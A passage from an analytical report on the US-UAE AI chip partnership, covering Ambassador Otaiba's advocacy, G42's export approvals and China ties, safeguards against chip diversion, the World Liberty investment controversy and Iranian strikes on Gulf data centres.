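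Otaiba's announcement, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), exists in two versions, both dated 28 May 2025. The version on the embassy's website in May 2026 names the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE as the partnership's "first mover", while the version online in August 2026 names the 5-gigawatt campus. The rest of the text is the same, including the plan for 200 megawatts in 2026. The embassy appears to have replaced one name with the other without changing the date. Stargate UAE is part of the campus, so both versions describe the same project, but the newer one is not reliable evidence of what Otaiba emphasised in May 2025.

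Approval for the chips took longer. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and gave a Saudi company, Humain, the same allowance. Otaiba welcomed the decision that day in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), but did not give a quantity.

On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue*. In February Otaiba told the business council that the initiative was moving from officials to "CEOs and dealmakers", in the council's words. In late March the State Department announced a group of investors to back it, with Mubadala as a founding member alongside SoftBank of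 Japan and Temasek of Singapore. Together they manage more than $1 trillion, The National reported.

At the February meeting, Otaiba expected the first chips to arrive in March. The war with Iran began three days after the meeting, and he announced the first delivery on 8 May. He did not say how many chips had arrived.

The campus was apparently not yet running in late October 2026. Otaiba said in May that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In September, Reuters reported that they were due by the end of the year, as did EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* on 26 October. Almheiri gives 500 megawatts for 2026 without explaining the difference, so the lower figure is safer. The later phases are less certain. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Iran's attacks had led officials to consider spreading those phases across the country, though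 G42 said work was going to plan.

### What the A:5 designation changes

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of trusted export destinations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's support during the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE reaffirmed that it would match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

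The same decision took the UAE off the missile-technology list and a similar list for chemical and biological weapons. That ended restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes, ten years after the embassy paid for its study. A:5 status also lets exporters use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to ship many sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, without applying for a licence each time. They must still meet conditions and keep records. In most A:5 countries the exception covers any eligible buyer, but in the UAE it covers only recipients the department has approved.

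Advanced AI chips shipped to the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. When the rule came out, the department was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for most A:5 countries, so the new status alone would have freed the UAE from it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of the rule, therefore applies the requirement to the UAE by name.

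| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
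| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | The department intends to review its applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | May ask to join the list |

To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not define that phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, therefore has nine months of licence-free access, and the terms for keeping it are unclear.

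Approved buyers must also follow separate restrictions on how they use the chips, and the department tightened these on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, its leading model in 2023. The requirement applies to G42 even though it is on the approved list. The department also warned that it could downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

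Otaiba presented the July decision as a reward for decades of cooperation. He wrote in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) that the decision "opens new doors" for research, trade and defence. He did not mention chips, the approved list or G42's deadline.

### Who negotiated

Otaiba has publicly explained most of these agreements, but other people were more visible in making them. Sheikh Tahnoon made the March 2025 visit that preceded the investment pledge and controls the company leading the campus project. Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, led the Emirati delegation to the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 and spoke for the country there, according to the foreign ministry's *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

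The public evidence shows Otaiba mainly as an advocate for the AI agreements. An ambassador would normally have worked on them in private too, and his part in the negotiations may have been large. But his statements credit the two governments in general terms, with none of the detail he gave about his own conversations before the Abraham Accords.

### The case he makes

He made that case most fully on 8 May 2026 at the AI+ Expo, a technology conference in Washington. The setting was friendly, as the Atlantic Council, which has taken Emirati money, was launching a report that rated the UAE an "advanced AI power", with 17.3 points out of 25. The embassy published the speech as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026).

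Much of his argument depends on the UAE's record of protecting American technology. He called the Regulated Technology Environment, the UAE's security rules for organisations that hold such technology, "a gold standard" overseen by both governments. In February he had compared the chip safeguards directly with the nuclear agreement, and in his May 2025 statement he cited the advanced American weapons the UAE operates.

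The nuclear record supports Otaiba's case, since the UAE accepted strict terms and built its reactors under them. But American officials gave the nuclear deal its nickname, while Otaiba is applying it to his own government's chip rules. Chips also pose a different security problem from nuclear fuel, which inspectors can count, because a customer abroad can use a chip's computing power without the chip leaving Abu Dhabi.

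He also promised loyalty to American suppliers. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said, adding that the UAE had "made a choice". Washington wanted this assurance after the Huawei dispute. If Reuters is right that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for the chips, the promise was also part of that deal. It concerns technology, though, and China remains one of the UAE's largest trading partners.

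He said the partnership appeals to American companies because their technology can serve "roughly half the world's population" from Abu Dhabi. The announcements of May 2025 had based a similar figure on the people living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. That circle includes most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East, and parts of Africa and Central Asia, but by a rough count it holds only about a third of the world's people. Distance also matters less for AI than for many online services, since a model often takes longer to write an answer than the answer takes to travel, so data centres in many other places could, like the campus, serve half the world.

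Finally, Otaiba presented AI as the successor to oil. The UAE had just left OPEC after nearly 60 years, and Otaiba told the audience that the organisation, which his father had led six times, was built for "oil-dependent states". He said that less than a quarter of the UAE's economic output now comes from energy, and that the country's "new club" is one of AI, advanced technology and trusted partners.

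He denied that the UAE had left OPEC because of production quotas. Yet it had argued with Saudi Arabia about its quota for years while spending heavily to expand its capacity. Oil also matters more than its share of economic output suggests, because oil revenue built the state funds that are now paying for AI. Leaving OPEC may show that the UAE is planning for a time after oil, but it also lets the country pump as much as it likes and sell more oil in the meantime.

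Otaiba wrote about the partnership again in a letter to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council dated 19 October 2026. The next day, Combs described his message as one of perseverance, continued investment and security agreements despite the conflict in the region.

### The risks he discusses

When Otaiba talks about the risks of AI, he mostly means the security of the equipment. His May 2025 statement deals with the diversion of chips and unauthorised access to them, and his November 2025 statement adds the protection of AI models and data. In his May 2026 speech, he acknowledged that the war had revealed the physical danger to data centres and energy facilities, and promised to "harden what needs hardening".

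He has said much less about what AI systems themselves might do. The May 2025 statement promises "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI" but does not explain what would make it safe. In the speech he said that AI must be "grounded in trust", meaning trust between governments and companies over who holds the technology. None of the four statements and speeches he published between May 2025 and July 2026 on the partnership discusses AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, criminal misuse of AI or workers losing their jobs to it.

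## Objections to the chip exports, and the evidence on each

### Safeguards against diversion

Chinese companies could benefit from chips in Abu Dhabi by renting their computing power, and hackers who broke into a data centre's network could copy an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, argues that Washington made both easier in July 2026 by letting G42 buy chips without licences. The US government had used conditions in those licences to limit Chinese access to Emirati data centres. The article adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

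Otaiba answers that the UAE already protects the technology, and its safeguards have grown in stages since 2024. In April of that year, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the companies developed in consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement as binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The audits are a real check because an American company risks penalties at home if controlled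 technology leaks, but they are not independent because Microsoft owns shares in G42.

The second safeguard is the Regulated Technology Environment, which covers G42's buildings, networks and staff. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* lists the scheme's main parts as physical and network access controls, staff screening, monitoring and logging. It is also meant to include audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments.

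The US government has partly vouched for the safeguards. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 chip approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an April 2026 State Department statement that called the environment "already operational". But both departments represent the American side of the partnership, and no independent audit appears to be public. The embassy's account of the safeguards names no outside auditor. BTW Media concludes that the controls "remain company-described commitments until implementation evidence is available."

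The third is a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture, which G42 announced in February 2026. G42 says it will verify where the chips are and who controls them, and continuously show American authorities how they are being used. The embassy says cryptography will also track every "token", the small unit of text that a model processes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system at a House hearing that month. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him calling it "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis".

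It is unclear how much of the system exists. In February G42 announced only its "intent to develop" the system, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, and the State Department's April statement said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. Yet on 1 July the embassy's commercial attaché, Almheiri, wrote that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips. There is no public evidence of what changed in those three months, so it is safer to treat the system as a pilot. In *American National Security for Sale*, the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee objects to the idea itself, arguing that G42 is in a position to define standards that suit its own wish to buy more chips.

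Monitoring can only enforce existing rules, and in July those rules had a gap. *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, explains when exporters still needed a licence. They needed one to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, or if they had reason to know that the chips would train a Chinese company's models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither requirement covered ordinary commercial rental by Chinese companies, so Just Security was right about the gap, at least for chips that G42 bought without a licence. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access has since narrowed the gap by covering large Chinese customers, but not small ones.

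Supporters reply that no data centre is perfectly secure. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* argues that Chinese hackers could also breach American sites, perhaps more easily, given how much work G42 had to do to satisfy US officials. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports a similar view from Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, who disputed what he called "inaccurate" commentary on the July rule. The comparison with American sites is fair for break-ins, but it does not address the concern about customers who rent computing power openly.

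A published audit by a firm that neither G42 nor Microsoft chose would do much to settle the question, as would giving American officials direct access to the usage records, without G42 deciding what they see. The Commerce Department already has an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register, but one officer cannot tell from visits who is using a chip remotely.

According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, a sale that could secure G42's access to chips after April 2027. G42 declined to comment on the talks. Just Security expects that such a sale would give Washington more oversight of the company.

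### G42's ties to China

Much of the distrust comes from G42's past. It built its infrastructure with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and did business with the Chinese genetics company BGI. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship. The Senate Banking Democrats write that he ran a social media app that US intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool.

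In 2023 the CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether G42 could be trusted with American technology. The Jerusalem Post summarised the episode in July 2026 from a Wall Street Journal report. Gannon examined the company's leadership, partnerships and security, and eventually relayed to Emirati officials the changes Washington wanted. G42 replaced Chinese equipment and accepted new security requirements, which prepared the way for Microsoft's investment. It cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

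On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about G42. His committee said it had seen documents linking Peng Xiao to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. In its *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42* (2024), the committee later credited its own inquiry with leading G42 to drop some Chinese partners. If Semafor's date is right, G42 dropped them before Gallagher wrote to Raimondo.

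That summer, Republican chairmen Michael McCaul of the Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, raised the matter again in a letter to President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. They asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state before the Microsoft deal entered its second phase, which would involve exporting advanced chips and model weights (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They also pointed out that Mohammed bin Zayed had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing.

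The letter was dated 10 July 2024, and Moolenaar's committee released it the next day. Republican and Democratic committee staff were travelling to the Gulf from 16 to 19 July to discuss chip exports and competition with China. They had asked to meet G42 and Emirati officials, but the meetings did not take place. A committee spokesperson told Alper, a Reuters reporter, that Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and had cited the letter.

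The embassy gave a different account. Its spokesperson said "there clearly was a miscommunication around the visit" and that the embassy had learned of the trip only shortly before the staff were due to arrive. The spokesperson added that the embassy had met many of the committee's members and staff in recent months and briefed the committee regularly. Saudi officials did meet the delegation, and the committee said they were "very eager" to do so.

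The accusation comes from one person, who spoke for one side in the dispute and had been briefed on the cancellations. But it is specific, and in the reply Reuters quoted, the embassy did not deny that Otaiba had stepped in. Late notice might explain a missed meeting, but not why he cited the letter. He probably did object to the visit, though only records of his exchanges with the committee could confirm it. The cancellation also went against his own conclusion from the ports affair that the UAE had to explain itself to Congress. The committee's spokesperson said the refusal had increased the committee's concerns and told Reuters to "expect Congress to get more involved".

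In 2026, the Senate Banking Democrats further claimed that US intelligence had reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. That would be the most serious charge against the company, but the headline of the Financial Times article they cite refers to "UAE technology". Passing on Emirati technology would show a link to China's military, but it would not show that G42 had diverted American goods. They also wrote that G42 had tried to hide its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. The Bloomberg article they cite reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund. Such a transfer takes the investments off G42's books, but it does not mean Abu Dhabi has given them up.

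American officials have accepted that G42 has changed. The Biden administration defended the Microsoft deal because it had forced G42 to break with Huawei. Helberg told the House in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, the company had cut its Chinese ties. The UAE as a whole has made a more limited shift. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials say they are "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties with it. The paper also finds that China is pressing hard to keep its technological influence in the region.

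Even within AI, Otaiba's promise of loyalty to American suppliers may have limits. Just Security interprets MGX's recent investment in a Paris data centre built around the French company Mistral as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside both the American and Chinese camps. The best test of G42's claims would be an unclassified version of the assessment that McCaul and Moolenaar requested, together with a full list of who now owns G42's former Chinese investments.

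### The World Liberty investment

Four days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons had launched the cryptocurrency company in September 2024, and Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Witkoff, according to the House Oversight Democrats (2026). G42's chief executive and general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

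In a second deal in May 2025, MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the money backing it. The Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would receive about $30 million. Later that month, Washington reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

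Many Democrats think this looks like payment for policy. On 11 February 2026, 15 House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the World Liberty stake had influenced the approvals, whether the decision came from the White House, and whether career officials had objected. The demands grew in July, when the department eased the export rules and promised to look favourably on MGX's applications. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "corrupt" and asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify. She and other Senate Democrats also called for hearings on whether Emirati money had affected policy on chips and arms.

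Helberg rejected the charge at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. No inquiry had found misconduct when TNW reviewed the affair in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nothing in the July rule shows that the investments influenced it, though a regulation would be unlikely to mention such influence.

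Neither the House letter nor the Senate report mentions Otaiba in its account of these deals. He attributes the UAE's access to its record as a partner. When the first approval came in November 2025, he said it "reflects the confidence that underpins our collaboration in advanced technology and national security", as quoted in UAE Preferred's *US, G42 strike AI chip deal in boost for UAE tech sector*.

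Some of the evidence supports him. The CIA's vetting and the Microsoft deal both came before the World Liberty investment, under a president with no stake in the company. In November 2025, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip allowance on the same day. The approvals were slow, and Just Security reports that the Commerce Department gave them only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Several of the ten policy decisions that the Senate Democrats list, such as dropping Biden's worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, are weak evidence of a favour to the UAE.

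The comparison with Saudi Arabia is less helpful in explaining the July 2026 decision, because only the UAE received the better status. The department's stated reason, Emirati support in the war with Iran, is plausible. But the department gave no reason in the rule for singling out MGX, the company that had used the Trump family's stablecoin. Just Security suggests that the Trump family's ties to Sheikh Tahnoon "may also have helped".

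The timing justifies an investigation but does not prove that the approvals were part of a trade. The Commerce Department's files should show who first proposed the approvals and what its career staff advised. The inspector general or a congressional committee with subpoena power could examine them.

### Data centres within Iran's range

Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets when it retaliated against the Gulf states in 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down when Just Security published its article that summer. It is unclear how much of the outage came from destroyed equipment and how much from lost power or precaution. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening the Stargate UAE site. After a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

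In the May speech in which he promised to "harden what needs hardening", Otaiba also said the UAE had "learned how to build in a dangerous neighbourhood" and would "close the gaps that were exposed" (Hussain, *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech 'bridge'*).

Hardening can protect a building against debris and near misses, and spare equipment elsewhere can keep a service running, but neither makes a 5-gigawatt campus hard to find. Otaiba's figures from March imply that as many as 140 missiles and drones had got past Emirati defences in less than three weeks. Emirati officials have considered spreading the campus's later phases across the country, which would limit the damage from any one strike but leave more sites to defend.

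The risk also raises the cost of building. Just Security estimates that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The article assumes that the war causes a six-month delay, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and adds war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The result depends on how long the war's effects last, but the assumptions are not extreme.

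The UAE could also lose many of its AI specialists if the fighting continued, because most were educated abroad. A workforce report that Just Security cites found that only about 15 per cent were educated in the UAE, whereas nearly 70 per cent of AI specialists in the United States were educated there.

The case for building in the Gulf anyway is that it has money and energy. The embassy quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House Middle East coordinator, who doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners who have both. It also quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who argues that Gulf data centres tied to American firms could outcompete China's technology across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. McGurk advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, and Soliman's institute accepted the $20 million gift that Otaiba arranged. Both men spoke in 2025, before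 Iran attacked any of these sites. Just Security, which is far more critical of the exports, agrees that cheap energy remains a reason to build there.

Satellite images suggest that construction has continued at the Stargate site, although the war has almost certainly slowed it. A better test of the risk will be whether Amazon restores its Emirati servers and whether American companies and their insurers commit their own money to the later phases of the campus.
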